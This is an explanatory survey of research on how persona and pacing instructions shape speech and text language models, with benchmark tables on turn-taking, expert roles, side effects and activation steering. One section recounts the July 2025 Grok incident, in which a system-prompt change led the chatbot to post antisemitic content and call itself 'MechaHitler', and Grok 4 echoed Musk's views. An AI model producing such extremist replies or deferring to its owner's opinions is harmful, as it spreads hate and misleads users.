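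Kim and colleagues also gave the doctor-and-patient type of scenario to pairs of text models. The table shows the proportion of conversations in which the judge found that a model kept its role at least part of the time. In the last column, the partner had instructions to keep changing the subject.

| Model | Form | Cooperative partner | Digressing partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Speech | 0.51 | 0.29 |
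| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Speech | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Speech | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Text | 0.82 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 0.88 | – |

Qwen3-8B played its assigned roles in 88 per cent of the text conversations, while the two speech models built on it, MiniCPM-o and Raon, did so in 62 and 68 per cent of theirs, respectively. The conditions were not identical, because the text models had a limit of 240 words instead of one minute and were given an extra paragraph asking for brief replies. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the problem comes from the move to live speech rather than from understanding the role.

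PersonaPlex scored 4.48 out of 5 on service questions, where the caller asks directly for something in the prompt. Its 0.51 comes from open conversations, where a doctor, for example, has to begin the consultation without being asked. PersonaPlex often didn't do this; Kim and colleagues found that it spent much of the early conversation on small talk, and in more than half of the conversations between two copies it never took up its role. The wording of the roles may also have contributed. PersonaPlex learned from plain statements such as an employer's name and a price list, while these roles are closer to fiction; the patient's begins "Swallowing is like glass."

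With the digressing partner, PersonaPlex lost its role more often than before, MiniCPM-o barely changed, and Raon kept to its role more often. A model's score with one kind of partner is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with another. All the partners here were models, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Asking for an exact number

F-Actor's prompts specify the number of backchannels and interruptions, and who should start the conversation. To test the model, Züfle and colleagues had two copies talk to each other, each with its own prompt.

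The main version of the model followed the instruction about who starts 99.8 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The team measured this after rewriting the stories in the prompts so that they no longer revealed who should start. When both copies of the model were told to start, they talked over each other. When neither was told to, about a second of silence passed before one spoke.

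This success depended on the model writing out its words as well as producing audio. A version without written text chose the right starter only 54 per cent of the time. Adding text raised this to about 89 per cent, and running the text slightly ahead of the audio raised it to 99 per cent or more. Writing the words first apparently helps the model connect a written instruction to its speech.

The counts were much harder to control. The correlation between requested and measured counts was 0.54 for backchannels and 0.25 for interruptions. Squaring these correlations shows that the request accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation between conversations in backchannels and 6 per cent in interruptions. If the counting software's errors were unrelated to the request, and as common on F-Actor's speech as on the reference dialogues, the true correlations would be about 0.59 and 0.34. Control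 would still be loose, and the counts also consistently fell short of the numbers requested.

Züfle and colleagues mainly blame the training data, in which such events are rare, with an average of only 0.9 interruptions per conversation. The kind of request probably matters too. Starting a conversation takes one decision, right after the prompt. To produce nine backchannels, the model has to spread them over hundreds of steps and keep track of how many it has already produced. Written text made a large difference to the starting instruction but none here, as the version without it had a backchannel correlation of 0.56.

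Temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely outputs, had a larger effect. The backchannel correlation was 0.54 at a temperature of 0.9, which Züfle and colleagues used for their main results, but fell to 0.30 at a temperature of 0.6. At low temperatures the model produced fewer backchannels and interruptions overall, presumably because silence is nearly always the most likely next output for a listener. A developer who lowers the temperature to get clearer speech could therefore weaken the prompt's control over pacing without noticing.

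Testing with two copies also makes the task easier, because both learned from the same synthetic dialogues and each is likely to pause in places that match the other's training. A human partner would be less predictable, which might lower F-Actor's correlations.

### How far training recordings set the pace

Two teams at NVIDIA each added calls from the Fisher corpus, a collection of unscripted telephone conversations in English, to a full-duplex model's training, with opposite results. The training data for the publicly released version of PersonaPlex includes 1,217 hours of these calls, the ones with machine-written prompts mentioned earlier. Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*, trained their model, Diffuplex, both with and without Fisher.

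Both teams used Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded user speech to a model. One part checks whether the model starts talking when the user pauses mid-turn. The table shows how often this happened (lower is better) and the delay before an ordinary reply.

| Model | Fisher calls added | Cut in at synthetic pauses | Cut in at real pauses | Reply delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex (research version) | No | 58.4% | 66.2% | 0.07 |
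| PersonaPlex (released version) | Yes | 35.8% | 43.1% | 0.17 |
| Diffuplex | No | 38.0% | 43.1% | 0.54 |
| Diffuplex | Yes | 67.9% | 66.7% | 0.40 |

The released PersonaPlex waits through pauses more often than the research version, and its backchannel frequency is about two thirds higher. Roy and colleagues credit the Fisher calls with the model's natural speech patterns and the synthetic dialogues with its ability to follow a task. But they also changed the speech synthesiser for the release. The one used for the research version generated both speakers of each service dialogue together, including the timing between them, while the new one voices one speaker at a time. The improvement at pauses could come from the Fisher calls or from the change of synthesiser.

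The Diffuplex comparison isolates the effect of the training recordings better. Diffuplex also separates timing from content. Every 80 milliseconds, one part of the model chooses whether to listen, start speaking, continue or stop, and another part composes the reply. Adding the Fisher calls to the training data made the model quicker to reply and much more likely to interrupt. Chen and colleagues conclude that fast-paced calls teach a model to react to silence without waiting for evidence that the user has finished.

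The Diffuplex paper cites PersonaPlex as another example of telephone recordings making a model hasty, but the example is weak. The PersonaPlex figures the paper uses match the research version, whose added training contained no Fisher telephone conversations, although the Moshi model it started from had learned from similar data. The version trained with Fisher handled pauses better. Telephone recordings therefore do not always make a model hasty, and their effect probably depends on what else is in the training data. The Diffuplex result does establish that changing the recordings alone can shift the rate of cutting in by 24 to 30 percentage points.

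Rewards during training can also have a large effect. Tyagi and colleagues improved SteerDuplex's timing with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It then cut in at 9 per cent of synthetic pauses, down from 26.5 per cent. When they optimised for giving way to interruptions, the model tended to stop even when the user had only said something like "mm-hmm", so they added a reward for carrying on. Neither of CharDuplex's two timing rewards covers users' pauses. Although CharDuplex is evidently good at playing a character, it cut in at 92.7 per cent of synthetic pauses and 81.5 per cent of real ones, almost exactly as often as before it practised with the simulator.

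By comparison, pacing prompts have had little effect on most of the models tested. Tang and colleagues ran the same conversations with and without a turn-taking instruction. PersonaPlex behaved as instructed in 47.0 per cent of the instructed cases, the second-best result of six models. But most of this apparent compliance was the model's usual behaviour, since adding the instruction changed its success rate by between −2.5 and +5.8 points, depending on the behaviour tested. None of those changes was statistically significant.

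The KAIST conversations suggest the same thing. In one task, a model had to press its partner for permission to do something, and the partner had to answer briefly and avoid committing itself. One such partner role reads "A word or two is a full answer from you". The table shows each model's share of the speaking time in the two roles, excluding moments when both spoke at once, calculated from the averages that Kim and colleagues report.

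| Model | Told to press | Told to answer briefly |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 51% | 47% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 41% | 38% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 63% | 61% |

Opposite instructions changed each model's share by only two to four points, while the models differed from one another by more than twenty. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the choice of model explained 74 per cent of the variation in cutting in at pauses, while the type of task explained about 2 per cent. One task explicitly told both speakers to cut in. These prompts sometimes give the instruction indirectly, so a plainer one might have worked better.

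Prompts can still control pacing to some extent. In the test by Tang and colleagues, an instruction to backchannel raised Gemini's success rate from 7.5 to 50 per cent, but instructions to interrupt made no difference to Gemini.

A prompt may also affect pacing for reasons unrelated to its meaning. All three published prompts for the Fisher calls begin "You enjoy having a good conversation." Roy and colleagues use that sentence alone as the prompt when they demonstrate PersonaPlex's backchannels. The model may well respond in the manner of a telephone call because the sentence always accompanied telephone calls in training. If so, a paraphrase such as "You like a good chat" might work less well. Comparing paraphrases would show whether this happens.

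## What persona instructions change in text chat, including what nobody asked for

In the speech models, a written role changed what the system said much more than when it said it. The effect is similarly uneven in text chat, where a persona easily changes tone, vocabulary and length but mostly does not change knowledge or accuracy. A persona can also change things nobody asked it to change, such as whether a reply has the requested number of sentences.

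### How one line affects every later word

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. If p is the persona line, x is the user's message and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(reply | p, x) = P(y₁ | p, x) × P(y₂ | p, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The persona appears in every factor, so it can shift every choice slightly. Suppose a reply has 40 places where either a technical term or an everyday word would fit. If the line "You are a cardiologist" raises the chance of the technical term from 5 to 10 per cent at each place, the expected number of technical terms rises from two to four. The persona also has an indirect effect, because once the model has written "hypoperfusion", that word is part of the sequence and makes further clinical terms more likely.

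These small shifts add up to a noticeable change in style, but whether an answer is correct often depends on a few tokens, such as a date or the letter of a multiple-choice option, and on what the model learned in training. A persona line does not change the model's parameters. It can change which knowledge the model uses, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

### What an expert role does to style

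Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions under different prompts. One prompt had no role, and another only named a profession ("You are an expert economist"). In a third condition, software chose the most suitable of 38 detailed expert roles for each question. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored several qualities of each answer separately on a five-point scale, without being shown which prompt had produced it.

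| Quality | No role | Short role | Detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The role made the answers deeper but less clear, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Detailed roles did slightly better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but worse on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

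Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, so some of the loss of clarity was arguably requested. Answers with detailed roles were also longer, and LLM judges can favour length, so the gain in depth may be smaller than it looks.

### Whether "you are an expert" improves accuracy

The advice to start a prompt with "Act as a {role}" spread among users soon after ChatGPT's release, and researchers soon tested it. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some did not compare the results with those from a prompt without a persona. The early results also conflicted. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) cites studies in which expert roles improved reasoning, but also a 2024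 test of 162 roles that found no reliable benefit.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved in 37 per cent of tasks when given the role of a moderately specialised expert. Gemma-2-27B got worse in 22 per cent of tasks when given the role of a very narrow expert, and improved in half as many.

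Irrelevant details in the prompt, such as a name or favourite colour for the model, did more damage, lowering accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Because this figure is the worst result from a group of names or colours, it would probably show some drop even if such details were harmless, but chance alone is unlikely to explain one this large.

Hu and colleagues found a more consistent loss in six small or older models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 with a very short expert persona and 66.3 with a long one. On open-ended questions scored out of 10, expert roles raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 but lowered the score for coding by the same amount. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but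 miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician's persona.

Their explanation is that a persona draws on behaviour from the later stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and adopt a tone, and that this interferes with recalling facts from the earlier stage. They did not test this directly, but another of their results fits it. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the rate at which models refused manipulative requests on one benchmark from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent, and models learn to refuse in the later stage. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the persona's field of expertise hardly mattered. Every persona improved these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, which suggests that the extra text, rather than the expertise, helped.

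*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gains, of up to 44 points. The study combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. The 44-point gain came from Gemma3-12B on algebra problems with five answer options. The model scored 20.9 per cent with the question alone, 23.2 with "Let's think step by step" and 67.3 with the role added.

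Guessing would give 20 per cent, and the same model solved 86 per cent of another set of mathematics problems without any role, so the low starting score probably reflects how the software read its answers. The software looked for the first token that could be an answer, so it might have counted a reply that began "A train leaves…" as option A. A role that changed the opening words could then change the score without changing the reasoning. On the other set of mathematics problems, the role added only one or two points. On a set of science questions, Gemma3-12B fell from 85.4 per cent with the question alone to 51.4 per cent with the role and the step-by-step instruction. Changes this large in both directions look more like an effect of answer format than of expertise.

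A role can also raise accuracy by changing a model's default choice. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) asked five medical models to decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on emergency patients with suspected strokes, but lowered it by about 10 points on routine cases. The role may have made the models more inclined to choose "emergency" without improving their medical judgement. That would raise accuracy in a group where most patients need urgent care and lower it in one where few do.

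Adding "bold" or "cautious" to the physician's role had no consistent effect. One model sent 72 per cent of patients to emergency care when cautious and 69 per cent when bold, while two others sent more when bold. Perhaps "cautious" is too vague, since a cautious doctor might worry about missing a stroke or about sending someone to hospital unnecessarily.

### When a persona interferes with other instructions

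The most direct evidence of unrequested changes comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took requests from logs of real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, and rewrote each one in two versions that were identical except that only one included the role. Both versions contained checkable constraints, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences" or a fixed closing phrase. A user simulator then continued each conversation for three to five turns. The table shows the change when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale.

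| Model | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Meeting all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

All eight models in the study met the constraints less often when they had a role, and Claude and Llama gained almost no depth from it. Software checked the constraints by fixed rules, so a judge's taste cannot explain the drop, and adjusting for reply length barely changed it. The drop was largest for constraints on the content of the reply and smaller for those on its outer structure. A role probably makes the model write as such an expert normally would, and experts' reports rarely avoid commas or stop after eight sentences.

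The gain in depth also held after adjustment for length and when judges from other companies scored a sample. In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis raised the depth score from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The reply without the role described a generic prediction method, while the reply with it addressed the shortage of positive cases in the data and warned that large amounts of fluid can be dangerous for patients with brain injuries.

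The results on truthfulness are much less clear. Replies from models given a role tended to contain slightly more unsupported statistics, names and citations, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. Ji and colleagues didn't check whether these details were false. Judges from different companies disagreed about whether the role made replies more correct or less correct about their subject. The loss of a role over a long conversation is a separate issue, known as persona drift.

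### Measuring movement in the wrong direction

Ji and colleagues could detect a side effect because they had decided in advance to count it. The framework of Chang and colleagues, introduced earlier with a request about formality, covers side effects more generally, as well as requests that change several attributes at once. A persona such as "a laid-back physicist" implies several changes at once, because it suggests difficult content in informal language.

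Suppose that a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.6, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The user wants it at 0.6 and 0.2, harder but less formal. The model produces a text at 0.8 and 0.6. The requested movement, r, and the actual movement, m, are then:

r = (0.6 − 0.3, 0.2 − 0.6) = (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5

m = (0.8 − 0.3, 0.6 − 0.6) = (0.5, 0), with length 0.5

The text moved as far as it should have, but in a different direction. To find how much of the movement was useful, multiply the two vectors attribute by attribute, add the results and divide by the length of r:

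useful movement = (0.5 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.4)) ÷ 0.5 = 0.3

The remaining movement, at right angles to the request, is √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4. The two scores follow:

miscalibration = (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4

side effect = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The total error is the straight-line distance between the requested and actual texts, √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45. In this example the user mentioned both attributes, so the side effect is a wrong mixture of requested changes rather than a change in an attribute the user didn't mention. The formula is the same for both kinds of side effect.

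Chang and colleagues applied these measures to 2,048 rewriting requests that involved reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The requests used direct instructions rather than personas. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but side effects remained severe. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest typical side-effect score of the models tested, at 0.718.

Some attributes also tended to move together. When asked only for harder text, Llama-3.3-70B usually made it more formal as well. Its typical total error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. Ordinary chat logs contain few unusual combinations of attributes, so a test based on them could easily miss this weakness.

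### Attempts to reduce side effects

Better prompts corrected the amount of change more than its direction. Chang and colleagues tried adding specific advice, asking the model to explain its edits, and telling it to change nothing else. The miscalibration of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.667 to 0.444 with specific advice and no instruction to change nothing else. Side effects stayed high with every prompt they tried.

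They had more success with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and software keeps the one with the smallest error. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a typical error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 had with one. The model can therefore produce better rewrites but seldom does so on the first attempt. Each doubling of N lowered the error by at most 0.031, so further improvement soon requires many more attempts. The method also works only for qualities that software can score reliably.

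Chang and colleagues also trained the small Llama model with reinforcement learning on a simpler task involving only difficulty and formality. The table gives average scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
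| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on total error made the model much better at making the requested amount of change, but side effects rose slightly. The original model's low side-effect score is partly misleading, because the model copied 13 per cent of the texts unchanged and so caused no side effects in them. It stopped copying texts after training.

Training almost removed the gap in side effects between natural and unusual combinations of difficulty and formality, but mainly because side effects rose for natural combinations, from 0.216 to 0.322. For unusual ones, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues nevertheless take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control difficulty and formality separately.

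### Changing a model's internal activations instead

A developer with access to a model's internals can bypass the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, the developer adds another list to these numbers while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the original list of activations, w is a direction associated with the desired behaviour and α sets the strength. A simple way to find w is to take the average activations for examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average for examples that don't. Adjusting α seems to offer finer control than a word like "slightly".

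In the first large comparison, prompts worked considerably better than activation steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could make two small Gemma models work 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. An LLM judge gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Prompting averaged 0.894 and the best activation method 0.543. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many supposedly meaningful features, scored only 0.165. Activation steering also had side effects of its own, since increasing the steering strength α made the answers less relevant to the user's request. A language model wrote the prompts, and the concept examples were also synthetic.

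Prompting still has a large lead on explicit instructions. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five simple rules, such as writing in lower case, avoiding commas or ending with the sentence "Hope this helps!" The table shows how often three open models complied while still giving an adequate answer.

| Model | No control | Prompt | Best activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
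| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 89.9% | 34.0% |

No activation method produced the exact closing sentence. A single added direction may make a whole reply more casual, but it is poorly suited to producing three specific words at a specific point. The high scores for prompting show that models can follow a simple rule well when it is the only special instruction. The losses in the persona study show that they have more trouble when they must also play a role.

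Activation steering did better when the goal was a general tendency. The best steering method outperformed prompting at recognising unsafe actions by 1.4 percentage points on Qwen and 2.3 on Gemma, but prompting was about five points better on Llama.

When Cai and colleagues used prompts to shorten the three models' reasoning, all three became less accurate on mathematics problems. Llama's reasoning became 29.6 per cent shorter, and its accuracy fell from 50.6 to 47.2 per cent. Activation steering shortened Llama's reasoning by at most 22.8 per cent, and accuracy with that method fell to 33.8 per cent. On Qwen and Gemma, activation steering shortened the reasoning by about 3 per cent at most, and accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly. All three models are small, and neither benchmark tests a persona in a long conversation, so the comparison might give a different result for a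 trait such as patience.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

Changing a deployed chatbot's instructions can have serious side effects. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. PolitiFact recounts that xAI updated Grok's published system prompt over the 4 July weekend in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the new instructions were to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if they were substantiated. On 8 July, Grok published antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

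xAI blamed a different change. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions. Dataconomy lists two of them: "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". In the full statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The old code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

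An instruction to reflect the tone of a post calls for an extremist reply when the post is extremist. It is probably harmless with friendly posts, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary posts might not notice the problem.

The update was active for 16 hours. xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July, removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. It restored the account on 12 July. Because xAI had changed the instructions twice within a few days, outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. xAI does not appear to have published figures that separate their effects.

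The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on political questions, which gives a better idea of the prompt edits' broader effects. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The effects of short instructions such as "be politically incorrect" thus varied considerably by topic.

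Further problems soon appeared in Grok 4, xAI's newest model at the time. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 15 July, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and matched its answer to that. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI then changed the prompts again to address these problems.

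## How closely the delivered behaviour matches the request

If a prompt asks for "um" in about half of all sentences, a developer can check the result by counting. F-Actor's prompts specified exact numbers of backchannels, and it produced fewer than they asked for. In an October 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues instead asked for hesitation in ordinary words, at three strengths, and counted the hesitations the models wrote.

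The models played callers in tests of voice agents, where a caller who never hesitates may make the test too easy. Wang and colleagues found that three widely used test systems publish the settings for their simulated callers but not how those callers behaved.

### Asking for "um" at three strengths

The team took 131 conversations between their simulator and a commercial telephone agent and picked 300 points where the caller was about to speak, at most three per conversation. Each model then wrote the caller's next turn from the same history. Gemini's content filter blocked one point, leaving 299.

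The instruction was to use "um" and "uh", repeat words (as in "the- the account"), make false starts and pause within sentences. Only the requested frequency varied: "occasionally" (at most once every few sentences), "regularly" (in roughly half of sentences) or "frequently" (in most sentences). The table gives the number of fillers such as "um" per 1,000 words.

| Requested frequency | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
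|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Occasionally | 19.3 | 25.0 | 37.1 |
| Roughly half of sentences | 33.2 | 75.4 | 64.1 |
| Most sentences | 34.7 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

Without the instruction, the models wrote almost no fillers, so the instruction accounts for nearly all of each figure. Stronger wording also produced more fillers, but only up to a point. When the wording changed from "roughly half" to "most", the rate rose by 5 per cent for gpt-4o-mini and 18 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 2 per cent for gpt-5. If "most" means three quarters of sentences, the rate should have risen by about 50 per cent.

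The same wording also had different effects on different models. At each strength, the highest filler rate was between 1.9 and 2.3 times the lowest. Gemini wrote the most fillers at the weakest strength, but gpt-5 wrote the most at the middle one. A developer who adjusts such a prompt on one model would have to count the fillers again after switching to another.

The three models agreed much more closely when Wang and colleagues used the instructions from tau-Voice, a benchmark for voice agents that Ray and colleagues published in 2026. These instructions list hesitations such as "um" and "you know" without giving a frequency, and all three models produced between 11.7 and 12.9 fillers per 1,000 words. Part of the twofold difference may therefore come from how each model interprets words such as "regularly".

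The tau-Voice rate is lower than the rate for "occasionally". The same instructions also tell the simulated caller to avoid filler words, but this contradiction does not explain the low rate. When Wang and colleagues deleted only the contradictory line, fillers and repetitions together rose from 13.7 to 16.7 per 1,000 words for gpt-4o-mini, a change small enough to be due to chance, and fell slightly for gpt-5 (12.3 to 11.5) and Gemini (12.6 to 11.8). However, they tested only one conflict in one prompt.

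### Whether the models fell short

Wang and colleagues conclude that models deliver less than the prompt specifies. This is clearly true of gpt-4o-mini, but their figures support it much less well for the other two models. The prompt specified a share of sentences, so the share of turns with at least one hesitation is a closer measure of compliance than the fillers per 1,000 words in the table above.

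| Requested frequency | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally | 16% | 31% | 60% |
| Roughly half of sentences | 29% | 79% | 85% |
| Most sentences | 29% | 81% | 94% |

The published rates imply that turns averaged only about 8 to 14 words, so a typical turn probably had one or two sentences. Suppose that every turn had two, and that each sentence had an even chance of containing a hesitation. The share of turns with at least one would then be:

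1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

At "roughly half", gpt-5 and Gemini both exceeded this 75 per cent, and if many turns had only one sentence, they exceeded the request by more. They may therefore have plateaued because they already hesitated too often at the middle strength, which left little room for an increase. Confirming this would require a count per sentence.

The models departed from the instruction more clearly in where they put the hesitations. The prompt called for hesitations to be spread naturally, but gpt-4o-mini put 63 to 67 per cent of its fillers on the first word of the turn, as in "Um, are you sure about that?" Gemini put 53 to 60 per cent there. The share for gpt-5 was lower but rose from 18 to 38 per cent as the requested frequency increased. A caller who hesitates only at the start doesn't test how a voice agent handles pauses halfway through a sentence, when it is most likely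 to cut in.

The models also left out some of the requested kinds of hesitation. Even at the strongest setting, gpt-4o-mini repeated words only 3 times per 1,000 and gpt-5 about 6 times, compared with 33 for Gemini. The prompt asked for false starts, but no model produced a longer restart, in which a speaker abandons a phrase and begins again.

Wang and colleagues also object that the hesitations were too evenly distributed. They divided the variance in hesitations per turn by the mean, which gives 1 if hesitations occur independently at a constant rate. Most prompted conditions scored between 0.6 and 1.0, so the counts varied less from turn to turn than chance would predict. They expect human hesitations to cluster in difficult sentences but did not check this against recordings of people. An instruction to hesitate "in most sentences" implies fairly even spacing, so some of this regularity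 is compliance with the prompt.

### Inserting hesitations by rule

As an alternative, Wang and colleagues let the model write a fluent reply and then have a short program add the hesitations before speech synthesis. The developer chooses a "tendency" between 0 and 1. At each gap between words, the program makes an insertion with a probability of 0.2 times the tendency. Half of the insertions are fillers, 30 per cent are repetitions and the rest are pauses. The expected rate of fillers is therefore easy to calculate:

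expected fillers per 1,000 words = 1,000 × 0.2 × tendency × 0.5 = 100 × tendency

At tendencies of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the team measured 28, 47, 65 and 84 fillers per 1,000 words. The rates fall short at the higher settings, probably because inserted words add to the total word count and the program skips email addresses and telephone numbers to avoid corrupting them. Between 11 and 16 per cent of the fillers fell on the first word.

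The program always treats the same reply in the same way, so a developer can repeat a test exactly. It also keeps the hesitations out of the conversation history, where they might influence the model's later replies.

However, the program ignores grammar and meaning. It produced "Are you sure uh, about that?", in which the filler splits a phrase that most speakers would probably keep together. It also cannot produce longer restarts. Its counts vary more from turn to turn than those from prompts, with a ratio of 1.15 to 1.29, probably because longer turns have more gaps between words, not because the program detects difficult sentences.

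Prompts to Gemini and gpt-5 did better than the program on one statistical test. Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the strength of the setting and the rate of hesitation in each turn. It was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.52 for gpt-5, but only 0.28 for the program and 0.25 for gpt-4o-mini. The program's figure is low mainly because short turns have few places to insert a hesitation, and 43 per cent of its turns were identical at all four settings. The program therefore controls the average over many turns well, but changing the setting often makes no difference to a particular reply.

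### Interruptions and backchannels in live calls

Interruptions and backchannels depend on what the other party is doing, so Wang and colleagues tested them in live calls. Their simulator considers both whenever the agent pauses for 200 milliseconds in mid-speech. It interrupts at most once per agent turn, only after the agent has said at least 12 words, and never when the agent is asking a question or making a request. The agent must also have been speaking for a minimum time:

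minimum time in seconds = 10 − 8.5 × tendency

A caller with a tendency of 0.3 waits at least 7.45 seconds before interrupting, and one with a tendency of 1 waits 1.5 seconds. The simulator allows the first backchannel, such as "mm-hmm", after the agent has said six words, and each further one in the same turn after another (25 − 17 × tendency) words. The table shows the results of 20 calls at each setting.

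| Tendency | Interruptions per agent turn | Backchannels per agent turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Higher settings produced more interruptions and more backchannels, but the setting values are not rates. Raising the interruption tendency from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the total only from 36 to 44 interruptions, each in 153 agent turns. The team tested each setting only against zero, so this small difference could be due to chance. No backchannel setting above zero can produce a caller who rarely says "mm-hmm", because the first one can always come after just six words of the agent's turn. The results also depend on the agent, which typically spoke for 7.9 seconds without a break. Wang and colleagues caution that their settings might not suit an agent with a different rhythm.

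For comparison, they ran 20 calls with tau-Voice, which uses a language model to decide when the simulated caller speaks. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, the software prompts the model to decide whether the caller should interrupt and, separately, whether it should backchannel, or signal that it is listening. In 346 agent turns, the caller interrupted 219 times and backchannelled 13 times.

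The caller interrupted 0.63 times per turn, which a developer would want to know before trusting a test that uses such a caller. This is weaker evidence that models ignore instructions about timing, because the interruption prompt lists considerations, such as whether the caller has heard enough to respond, but does not specify a rate. The software queried the model about 3.7 times per turn, and 17 per cent of those queries led to an interruption. Querying half as often might have reduced the number of interruptions considerably without any change to the prompt.

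The model may even produce few backchannels because it is following the prompt. The prompt allows a backchannel only if the caller has made no sound in the last few exchanges, with "no" as the default answer when in doubt. In an ordinary service call the caller speaks in almost every exchange, so a model that applied this condition strictly would almost never backchannel. The prompt also suggests about one backchannel for every four to six sentences of extended agent speech, but the model could seldom meet that rate without breaking the stricter condition.

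### How much weight the audit can bear

Wang and colleagues all worked at Dialpad, which sells voice agents and paid for the study, and they compared prompts with rules they had proposed themselves. The design of the comparison also favours the rules, because a program that inserts hesitations in proportion to a setting is bound to respond to that setting, whereas a model has to interpret a sentence. However, the paper prints the main prompts and rules in full, so other researchers could repeat most of the counts.

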